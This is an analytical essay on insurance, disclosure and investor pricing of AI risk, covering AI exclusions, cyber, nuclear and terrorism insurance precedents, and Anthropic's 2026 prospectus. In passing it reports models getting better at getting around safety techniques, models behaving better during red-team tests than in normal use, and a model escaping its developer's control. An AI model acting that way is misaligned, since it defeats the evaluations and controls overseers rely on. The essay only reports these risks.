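The Harvard economist Roland Fryer begins his criticism of current AI laws in *The Economics of Regulating AI* with the same problem of hidden information. A regulator often can't observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and a developer that knows this will act strategically. Fryer counts New York's rule that developers report incidents within 72 hours as part of a system that is "vast, fragmented and largely incoherent". He also describes companies that gave up hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms chose more fairly than people did.

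Screening fits Fryer's diagnosis better than a reporting duty does. A developer can word a report to make itself look careful, but it can't take a large deductible without bearing more of its own losses. But an insurer needs to know the 10 and 40 per cent figures in the example before it can set the two prices. Screening can separate the two kinds of company, but it doesn't show how dangerous either kind is, so the insurer still needs data on past incidents.

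Deductibles are also a poor way to screen frontier developers. An overconfident developer would choose the high-deductible policy meant for careful ones. And a developer with $3 billion could readily accept a $5 billion deductible, because its victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay.

### Exclusions and the ordinary business policy

Most businesses don't yet have a policy that prices AI risk. Their general liability, professional and cyber policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and insurers have absorbed the losses. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). More than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in silent cover, according to an AIUC study (described in Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

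Silent cover is cheap because insurers haven't charged for the risk, but a client can't be sure it will pay. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. CSIS cites the ruling as an example of what can happen when a policyholder relies on wording that doesn't mention the risk.

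In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy.
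- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a firm's products and completed work.

The wording is broad. Lyons explains that CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" any system that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. The forms would make little difference to the travel company's insurance against wrong refunds, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage. They would matter if its chatbot defamed somebody or gave a traveller dangerous medical advice.

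It isn't clear how many insurers use the forms. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions with state regulators, most based on Verisk's wording. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG have all filed exclusions of some kind. W. R. Berkley wrote its own, which bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

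But a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI. So "retreat" may be too strong a word for what insurers have done so far, though Verisk is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

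Insurers and brokers disagree about the effect of exclusions. Lam argues that an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the client at all. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both could be right, because an exclusion lets insurers keep selling the rest of the policy but removes more coverage as more software contains AI.

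### New cover and its limits

While some insurers exclude AI risks, others explicitly cover them. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models. It agrees an accuracy target with the client and pays if the model falls short. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for errors such as false answers, and AIUC sells up to $50 million for failures by AI agents. CFC, another specialist, added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

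In late 2026, Cowbell launched a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026)). Coalition followed in December with additions that confirm and extend the AI cover in its cyber policies (Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026)). However, TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports the broker Aon's finding that insurers are mainly changing their wording and selling selected products, and have not created a broad new class of insurance.

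Most of these products insure businesses that use AI, and their limits are tiny compared with a frontier developer's possible losses. AIUC's $50 million limit is 5 per cent of California's $1 billion damage threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, but no outsider prices the risk unless the captive buys reinsurance.

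### Which AI risks look insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people coded whether public materials showed the threat as covered, excluded or "silent", meaning unclear. They found a position in only 461 pairs, of which 52.7 per cent were covered, 27.5 per cent silent and 19.7 per cent excluded.

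Leung and colleagues' count suggests much wider cover than a Geneva Association table reproduced in CSIS, which sets 14 AI risks against eight ordinary types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two counts measure different things. Leung and colleagues included 14 AI-specific products and accepted marketing claims as evidence of cover, so they call their figure an upper bound. The Geneva table overstates the gaps in cover, because many of its combinations would be uncovered for any technology. An employment policy, for example, doesn't cover patent disputes whether or not AI is involved.

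Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers. Insurers explicitly cover the first, which includes false answers and "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. The second consists of risks that older policies might or might not cover, such as employees using AI tools without permission. The third consists of risks that some insurers exclude and others may cover. The fourth lies outside ordinary insurance, and the most important risk in it is that many businesses depend on one model.

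The study also judges particular threats against six conditions for insurability. Three of its examples show how different AI risks can be:

| Condition | False answers | Unapproved use by staff | Many clients on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Insurers can assess their chance and size | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| One client's loss is independent of another's | Yes | Yes | No |
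| The largest loss has a limit | Yes | Partly | No |
| Clients can afford the premium | Yes | Partly | No |
| The loss isn't the client's deliberate act | Yes | No | Yes |

The first column is optimistic. If a fault in a model that thousands of clients share causes the false answers, the clients' losses aren't independent, and the risk also belongs in the last column. None of the products in the study covers the build-up of such losses across many insurers' clients.

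Leung and colleagues had no data on the claims insurers paid. In a companion paper, they compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which didn't appear in any of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Some of the mismatch may come from reporting, since a model that slowly becomes less accurate rarely makes the news. But the mismatch also suggests that insurers have started with risks they can measure and sell cover for, which aren't always the ones that hurt people most often.

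Leung and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers they studied, but several other writers in this field do have a financial interest. AIUC's co-founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, co-wrote with Trout the case for using insurance to make AI secure. AIUC sells insurance, audits and certificates for AI agents (Fortune, 2025), so it gains if businesses conclude that their old policies leave them exposed. Its 90 per cent figure may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want a second estimate.

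### Whether missing information explains the exclusions

CSIS bases its complaint that insurers lack information on nine tests of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. When Jia and colleagues applied the tests to generative AI, it did worst on the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what clients and insurers know. They describe these ratings as subjective. CSIS considers the information gap the most fundamental of the three problems and expects the other two to become easier to fix once it closes.

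This is plausible for ordinary policies. If every business had a reliable incident record, the travel company could get its $24,000 premium, and the safe groups that left the pool could come back. AXA XL's decision to cover companies that control their own models, but not those that use someone else's, also fits the explanation.

Disclosure is less useful for pricing the largest risks. Even a complete incident record wouldn't show the cost of a disaster that has never happened, because the client doesn't know it either. The record also wouldn't make clients' losses independent of one another. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whom CSIS quotes, says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". If disclosure revealed that 60 per cent of an insurer's clients used the same model, the insurer might well sell less cover.

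OpenAI's experience also suggests that information isn't the only obstacle. A developer can open its files to underwriters, yet OpenAI reportedly got only $300 million of cover. Kalinich attributed this to the industry not yet having enough capacity for frontier developers, meaning capital that insurers were willing to risk. Underwriters may also have struggled to interpret what they saw, so the case doesn't rule out an information problem. EconoFact cites both poor data and the fear of extremely high costs.

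Insurers may also have a commercial reason for exclusions, since a company that loses AI cover from its general policy may pay extra to get it back. CSIS quotes Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, as saying that insurers excluded cyber risk in the same way and then created a new product for it. Partly because of that history, Abraham and Sharkey think in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They recommend looking at each kind of AI liability separately, and when the risks are separated this way, their optimism is easier to accept for chatbots than for catastrophes.

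Low policy limits weaken the incentive to take precautions even if the insurer knows everything about the risk. In the earlier example, a $40 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of $10 billion of harm from 1 to 0.4 per cent. If that developer's policy pays at most $300 million, its expected claims are $3 million a year, and the precaution would reduce them by $1.8 million. Even with expenses and a charge for capital added, an insurer could hardly offer a discount close to $40 million, so any further reason to take the precaution would have to come from the developer's fear of losing its own money.

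## What cyber, nuclear and terrorism insurance show

Insurers have priced unfamiliar dangers before, so we can use their record to test whether better information leads to better prices and then to more care. Cyber insurance comes closest to an experiment because, from 2002, American states began requiring companies to disclose thefts of personal data, while companies could keep most other attacks secret.

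### How a disclosure law helped to create cyber insurance

California passed the first of these laws, SB 1386, after a breach at a state data centre exposed information about thousands of public employees. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that people who learned their data had been stolen sued the companies that had lost it, so the companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. A 2015 study cited in the paper found that the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people.

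Breach notices helped the cyber insurance market to start, partly by giving victims a reason to sue. They also gave insurers a rough count of breaches. Most early cyber policies covered only breaches because insurers, Schwarcz and Wolff found, had at least some data on them and almost none on ransomware, espionage or attacks that knock a website offline.

The government hoped the market would do much more. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help it grow. The argument was that insurers could see from their claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They could also update their requirements at every yearly renewal, while a regulation might take years to pass. Supporters of AI insurance now make a very similar argument.

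### The ransomware surge

Ransomware locks a company's files until the company pays. Insurers hadn't expected the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens*, premiums commonly rose by 100 to 150 per cent for large companies and often by more for mid-sized ones.

The surge shows up in the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. Trout gives 40 to 60 per cent as a typical target. Above 90 per cent, the insurer has charged too little or had an unusually bad year. Below 40 per cent, it may be charging so much that it loses customers.

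| Year | Loss ratio | US cyber premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.6% | $2.3 billion |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $2.8 billion |
| 2021 | 65% | $4.8 billion |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $7.1 billion |
| 2025 | 53.0% | $7.5 billion |

The first two ratios are averages for the 20 largest insurers, from Insurance Journal (2021). The 2021 ratio is from Insurance Thought Leadership, and the last two are from the rating agency AM Best, as reported by Reinsurance News. The premiums up to 2024 are from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) gives the 2025 figure and attributes most of that year's growth to one insurer moving business from an offshore company to an American one.

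Insurers varied widely around the 2020 average, from 24.6 per cent at one to 114.1 per cent at another. Prices then rose steeply. Dividing the NAIC's premiums by the number of policies gives an average of about $690 in 2020 and $1,860 in 2022. The number of policies fell slightly between those years, so new customers don't explain the increase, though some clients may have bought more cover.

A price rise like this does little to reward care. If an insurer raises a careful client's premium from $50,000 to $125,000 because criminals have attacked other companies, the client learns that ransomware has become more expensive, but not whether its own defences are any good.

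### What more reporting would have cured

If companies had been required to report ransomware attacks from the start, insurers would have known sooner how often they happened and how much they cost. Schwarcz and Wolff have good grounds for this claim, because early cyber policies covered the incidents for which a reporting law had produced data. Mandatory reporting would still have left other problems unsolved.

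Cyber attackers adapt, so an insurer can charge too little even when it has accurate data on past losses. Suppose an insurer knew at the end of 2018 that ransomware had hit 2 per cent of its clients, at $100,000 each. It would charge $2,000 per client for expected claims in 2019. If criminals then hit 4 per cent of clients and took $300,000 from each, it should have charged $12,000. Prompt reports would reveal the change within weeks, but the insurer would still have to honour policies already sold at the old price.

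Criminal gangs don't announce new tactics, but an AI developer knows when it is about to release a more capable model and could warn its insurer first. This warning would help most with accidents, because criminals will also find new ways to misuse a model after its release.

Reports of attacks would also have left insurers unsure which safeguards work, because the reports cover only the victims, and insurers also need to know about the companies that escaped attack. Suppose that 100 companies in a market of 10,000 report break-ins, and that 60 of them used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If 9,000 companies in the market used it, those without it were six times as likely to suffer a break-in (4 per cent against 0.67 per cent). If only 6,000 used it, the two rates would be the same.

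Insurers ask every client about its defences, but their files have not filled this gap. A company that truthfully says it uses multi-factor authentication may have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Claims records are often no better, because the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place. A law could require companies to report that information, though they would then have more reason to fear lawsuits.

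Finally, insurers compete for customers. Schwarcz and Wolff say that clients and brokers press for quick, unobtrusive assessments, so an insurer that insists on inspecting a client's network may lose the client to a rival with a shorter form. If incident reports were published, both insurers could consult them at little cost, but the client would be no more willing to accept an inspection.

Prices in 2026 show the same pressure. Insurers had cut cyber prices for eight quarters in a row by the end of March, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), even though the loss ratio had risen for two years. Insurers could see their claims rising, so a lack of information doesn't explain the cuts. The cuts may not be reckless, because the loss ratio of 53 per cent is still within Trout's normal range and competition should bring down prices that rose too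 far. But third-party claims are up 30 per cent and take longer to settle, so the final cost of the cheaper policies isn't known yet.

### The reporting rule that still hasn't arrived

In 2022, two decades after California's breach law, Congress created a general duty to report cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) required the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the detailed rule. Companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

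CISA proposed its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The draft final text isn't public. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists basic matters that companies may still contest, including who must report, what they must report and when.

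Even the finished rule may help insurers less than Schwarcz and Wolff hope. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* estimates that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, whereas the NAIC counts nearly 4.4 million American cyber policies. More than half of those policies, though, are small additions to other policies. The reports would also go to CISA, so insurers would depend on what CISA published about them.

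The delay matters for AI as well, because lawmakers can agree that insurers need data and still take more than four years to start collecting it. California's AI reporting rules took effect about three months after the governor signed them, but they cover far fewer companies and incidents.

### Trout's reply

Trout, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, argues that they underrate what cyber insurers have learned. Many insurers now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and cloud providers share with them some of what they know about clients' security. Insurers have also broadly agreed to demand certain safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack.

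There is some evidence that companies have become harder to extort. Average ransom payments by American clients of the broker Aon fell by 77 per cent in 2024, which the NAIC attributes to better controls and negotiation. But the number of cyber claims rose by almost 40 per cent that year. Neither figure isolates the effect of insurance, since companies also improve their defences because they fear attacks.

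An insurer could test an AI model in a similar way by red-teaming it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Trout points out that this is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power station. But the insurer would need access to the models a developer uses only internally, and the results would be misleading if a model behaved better during tests than in normal use. The tests can also cause losses, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

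Trout also argues that insurers can reduce risk without pricing each developer's safeguards accurately. They can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard. And even a premium based only on a company's size makes the company pay more as it does more of a risky activity.

Suppose an insurer charges a frontier developer 0.5 per cent of its $20 billion revenue, or $100 million a year. A new product that brings in another $2 billion would add $10 million to the premium. That might stop a launch that would barely break even, but not one that would make a $500 million profit. The $40 million precaution from the earlier example would still not lower the premium. Crude pricing can therefore slow a developer slightly, but it doesn't reward it for being careful, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff were writing about.

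They could accept much of Trout's reply. Trout agrees that governments must require transparency and sees California's act as a step in the right direction, partly because such rules make it harder for insurers and their clients to hide evidence. The larger disagreement is over catastrophes, which Trout thinks insurers can price well if they know their policies cover them.

### Whether cyber insurers have priced a catastrophe

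Trout's case for cyber insurance is based on loss ratios. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet the American cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4 per cent. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports showed no large rise in premiums.

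The NotPetya figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because cyber insurers came through the attack comfortably in large part because others paid for it. Even on 2019's premiums of $2.3 billion, a loss ratio of 32.4 per cent means only about $750 million in claims, so most of the $3 billion must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers elsewhere. The drug company Merck, for instance, claimed $1.4 billion on its property insurance.

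Loss ratios also can't show whether insurers charge enough for a disaster that hasn't happened. One estimate that Trout cites puts the worst American cyber loss expected in 250 years at $30 billion, more than three times the $9.1 billion in premiums that insurers, including foreign ones, collected in 2024. A loss of that size once every 250 years would cost insurers an average of $120 million a year, or 1.3 per cent of those premiums. In a year without such a loss, their accounts would look almost the same whether or not they had included that $120 million in their prices.

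Cyber insurers limit their risk through policy terms and reinsurance as well as price. They exclude some state-sponsored attacks and attacks on infrastructure, and cap how much each policy pays. In 2022, they passed between half and two thirds of global cyber premiums to reinsurers. Trout acknowledges that the market's profits reflect both careful policy terms and accurate pricing.

Trout treats the ransomware surge as a separate failure. The pandemic sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. In Trout's view, insurers failed to foresee this side effect of a pandemic rather than the risk of cyberattack. This explains part of the surge, but Schwarcz and Wolff date its start to 2019, before COVID-19 spread, and the loss ratio rose by about 12 percentage points between 2017 and 2019.

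### Nuclear power

Trout's strongest example is nuclear power. Electricity companies didn't want to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. After Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which required insurance and provided government backing for it, American insurers pooled their money in a body now called American Nuclear Insurers.

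A 1981 study worked backwards from the premiums to estimate how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core, and arrived at about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study, the Rasmussen Report, had estimated once in every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between one accident every four years and one every 200. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

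The comparison shows that insurers can estimate a risk better than official experts with very little data, but it has limits. Besides expected claims, a premium covers expenses, uncertainty and capital. If the 1981 study didn't remove these, and only half of the premium was for expected claims, the insurers' real estimate was nearer once in 800. They may have been closer to the truth because they charged extra for what they didn't know, which is useful but doesn't show that they understood reactors better.

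Core damage also isn't necessarily catastrophic. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted but little radiation escaped. Insurers had to price accidents only up to their policy limits, and after inflation, the most they will cover has barely grown since 1957. So they have a good record of how often serious accidents happen, but no comparable record of what the very worst one would cost.

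Nuclear insurers managed to distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each plant and can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. Its ratings broadly agree with reports by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index compiled by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The index is usually confidential, and plants accept the inspections as a condition of doing business with the insurer. Nuclear insurance is therefore stronger evidence for giving insurers good information than for making that information public.

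The government priced its own coverage much more crudely. Trout (2024) explains in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government set fees for its promise to cover larger losses by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Two plants of equal size paid the same fee even if one was far better run, so operators couldn't lower their fees by taking more care.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few operators, so a specialist insurer could study each one closely. In both industries, an accident could hurt many third parties. But a reactor changes slowly over decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times during a single policy. Nuclear operators also have to buy insurance, and the law makes clear who pays after an accident, but neither is true of AI developers. Trout credits insurers with part of the large fall in serious nuclear incidents,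 though government inspectors and the industry's own institute were working on the same plants, so the insurers' share is hard to measure.

### Terrorism and COVID-19

Before September 2001, American insurers normally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage. Many then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. The premium for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold per dollar of cover. Banks often lend only to insured projects, so major construction stalled until the government agreed to share the risk.

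Trout classes the attacks as an "unknown unknown", a danger that insurers hadn't considered at all, and concludes that insurers do badly with these but well with dangers they recognise and can't measure precisely. The category doesn't fit perfectly, because American insurers already knew about terrorism. Earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars of damage, yet insurers didn't change their prices and still covered terrorism at no extra charge. Knowing about a danger therefore doesn't guarantee that insurers will price it.

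More disclosure by policyholders would hardly have helped either, because an airport or the owner of an office tower did not know what the attackers were planning. Frontier AI is different because a developer's own tests can reveal some dangers before they cause harm. But when a criminal misuses a model in a way that nobody tested, the risk is more like terrorism.

Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. They had records of past epidemics and models of how disease spreads, and in some countries the rules on how much capital they must hold explicitly include pandemics. Insurers that cover businesses' lost income during interruptions took heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts read the wording differently.

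The insurers of lost income are the closer match for most AI cover today. Like insurers with "silent AI" in their policies, they had promised to pay for a broad class of losses without asking whether one cause could trigger thousands of claims at once. The life insurers could study deaths from many past epidemics, including the 1918 influenza, but AI insurers have no equivalent record for a model that escapes its developer's control.

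AI developers publish long reports on catastrophic risk, so by Trout's test insurers now know about it. Yet Trout expects insurers who notice the risk to exclude it, as many did with terrorism after 2001. In nuclear power and terrorism, private cover for catastrophe became widely available only with government support. Knowing about a risk helps insurers set a price once they have a reason to offer cover, but it can also lead them to refuse cover.

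### Asking insurers to cost an attack

Under the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created in 2002, the US Treasury writes a detailed scenario each year, describing an event insurers have never seen, and asks them to estimate their losses from it (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). This "data call" began in 2016 and has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums. At least 90 per cent respond.

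In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and crash it into data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the types of building affected, and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Insurers estimate the damage, lost business and disability claims under their own policies, then calculate how much they would pay and how much the government would owe under the programme. An outside body combines the answers and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees them.

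The exercise can reveal correlated losses that an insurer hadn't noticed. An insurer might have sold separate policies to three data centres, two of their suppliers and a hospital that stores its records there, and learn only from the scenario that one crash would bring claims from all six. Because most of the market takes part, the Treasury can also estimate total losses. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, they came to more than $240 billion, over seven times the insured losses from the September 2001 attacks, not adjusted for inflation. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

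These answers give the size of a loss, information that AI developers' disclosures almost entirely lack. But the scenario assumes the attack happens, so estimating the loss doesn't show how likely the attack is.

Insurers can also answer the Treasury's question because they know where their clients' buildings are. If the Treasury asked them to estimate the losses from the failure of a widely used AI model, many would first have to find out which of their clients use it.

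## How investors and business customers respond to disclosed risk

Investors who buy shares in a frontier developer take on its risks along with its profits at a single price, whereas an insurer can refuse to cover a catastrophe. Business customers similarly weigh risks against benefits when they choose a model. Both investors and customers can act on what developers publish without waiting for a court ruling or an insurance policy.

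### How a risk enters a share price

A company is worth the cash its owners expect to receive, discounted because they have to wait for it and may never get it. If the cash flow grows at a steady rate, the value is roughly:

*value = C / (r + h − g)*

C is next year's cash flow, r is the yearly return investors demand, g is the yearly growth of the cash flow, and h is the yearly chance of an event that ends the company. h acts like an increase in the discount rate, so investors who face a 1 per cent chance of losing everything each year need about one more percentage point of yearly return to make up for it.

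Suppose next year's cash flow is $1 billion and investors demand a 10 per cent return. The table shows the company's value at two growth rates.

| Yearly chance of a firm-ending event | Value if cash flow grows 5% a year | Value if it grows 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| 1% | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 2% | $14.3 billion | $25 billion |

A 1 per cent chance of ruin lowers a company's value by about 17 per cent with 5 per cent growth, and by a third with 8 per cent growth. The loss is larger with faster growth because more of the cash would come in distant years that the company may not reach.

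Owners have a strong motive to prevent anything that would destroy the company. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion cut its yearly chance of ruin from 1 to 0.9 per cent, its value would rise by about $25 billion, so a precaution that achieved this for $40 million a year would be well worth the money.

Harm to strangers usually has a much smaller effect. In the earlier example, a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, so it expects to pay $100 million a year in damages if victims always win. If those damages grow along with the company, they lower its value by about $2 billion. The $40 million precaution would save $1.2 billion of this and cost $0.8 billion. The net gain of $400 million makes the precaution worthwhile, but it is less than 0.03 per cent of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements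 in the share price. If victims can't make the developer pay, their losses don't enter the formula.

### What better information does to the price

*AI Governance through Markets* contains two formulas for the way investors treat uncertain AI projects. The first is:

*RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)*

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how far the return may stray from its average), and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. For an investor whose λ is 0.5, a project with an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $40 million is worth $100 million − 0.5 × $40 million, or $80 million.

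In the second formula, λ depends on how much less investors know than the company does:

*λ(I) = λ₀·e^(s·I)*

In the formula, I is the gap in knowledge, λ₀ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty when there is no gap, and s is the investor's reaction to the gap. Tomei, Jain and Franklin plot the formula for a nervous investor (s = 0.5) and a complacent one (s = −0.5). If λ₀ is 0.5 and the gap is 1, the nervous investor values the project at $67 million and the complacent one at $88 million. With full disclosure, both would value it at $80 million. Disclosure would therefore raise the price of a company that investors had feared too much and lower the price of one they had trusted too much.

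These formulas are illustrative, as Tomei and colleagues give no measured values for I or s. The second formula fits either reaction, depending on the sign of s. The first formula handles tail risk poorly. An even chance of ending up $40 million above or below the average has almost the same standard deviation as a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 million, so the formula deducts almost the same amount for both. The paper also defines E(X) as the investor's private return, which leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it.

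### Anthropic's prospectus and listing

A company that offers shares to the public has to publish a prospectus explaining what could go wrong for buyers. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The risk factors section, the 69,800 words Chakravorti wrote about, takes up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

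Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company feared that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It reported that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which might make their alignment harder to measure. It also warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover, and that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

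Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company offered 980 million of them at $83 each, above an earlier range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, up 17 per cent (KSL, *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*). The company was then worth $1.75 trillion. American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

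The first-day rise in Anthropic's share price is the difference between the price at which Anthropic sold the shares and the price the public paid the next day. Buyers and sellers at both prices had access to the same risk factors, so the rise does not show that the prospectus's warning about the end of the world led investors to pay more. Nor was there an earlier price reaction to measure, because the prospectus came out more than three weeks before the first trade, when Anthropic had no public share price.

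In the meantime, an amended filing added third-quarter results, including $17.0 billion of revenue, an operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same filing contained new text about AI safety, so even a share price from that week would have reflected both. Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as a company's future value, are a rough substitute for a share price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they marked Anthropic down by about 4 per cent in late October, but in response to its revenue.

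### What investors may have been thinking

The simplest explanation is that investors thought the risk was small, though not necessarily zero. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is a yearly chance of about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent. Using this as h in the formula would cut the value of the slower-growing company by 10 to 22 per cent. An investor who accepted the higher figure but expected growth of 6.5 per cent would still pay slightly more than one who expected 5 per cent growth and no risk.

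Investors may also have known about the risk already, in which case the warning gave them no reason to change their minds. Anthropic's leaders had warned of catastrophe for years. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. The article, published seven weeks before the risk factors became public, joked about how lawyers would word them.

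Investors may also have taken the danger seriously but expected other people to bear it. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's prospectus covers harms that might cost Anthropic money but leaves out the harm its products might do to everyone else. Chakravorti wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement". With Oxfam, Chakravorti has built a register of 103 AI risks, which includes people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. A Public Risk Statement would move the share price only if investors expected shareholders to end up paying for the harms, and shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares.

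Or investors may not have given the warning much thought. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary business. Such a brief mention is easy to miss in a 94-page document. Analysts tended to focus on what they could quantify. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from one of Anthropic's computing suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the interviewer asked about rogue models, but the detailed questions the analyst wanted the prospectus to answer were about computing capacity.

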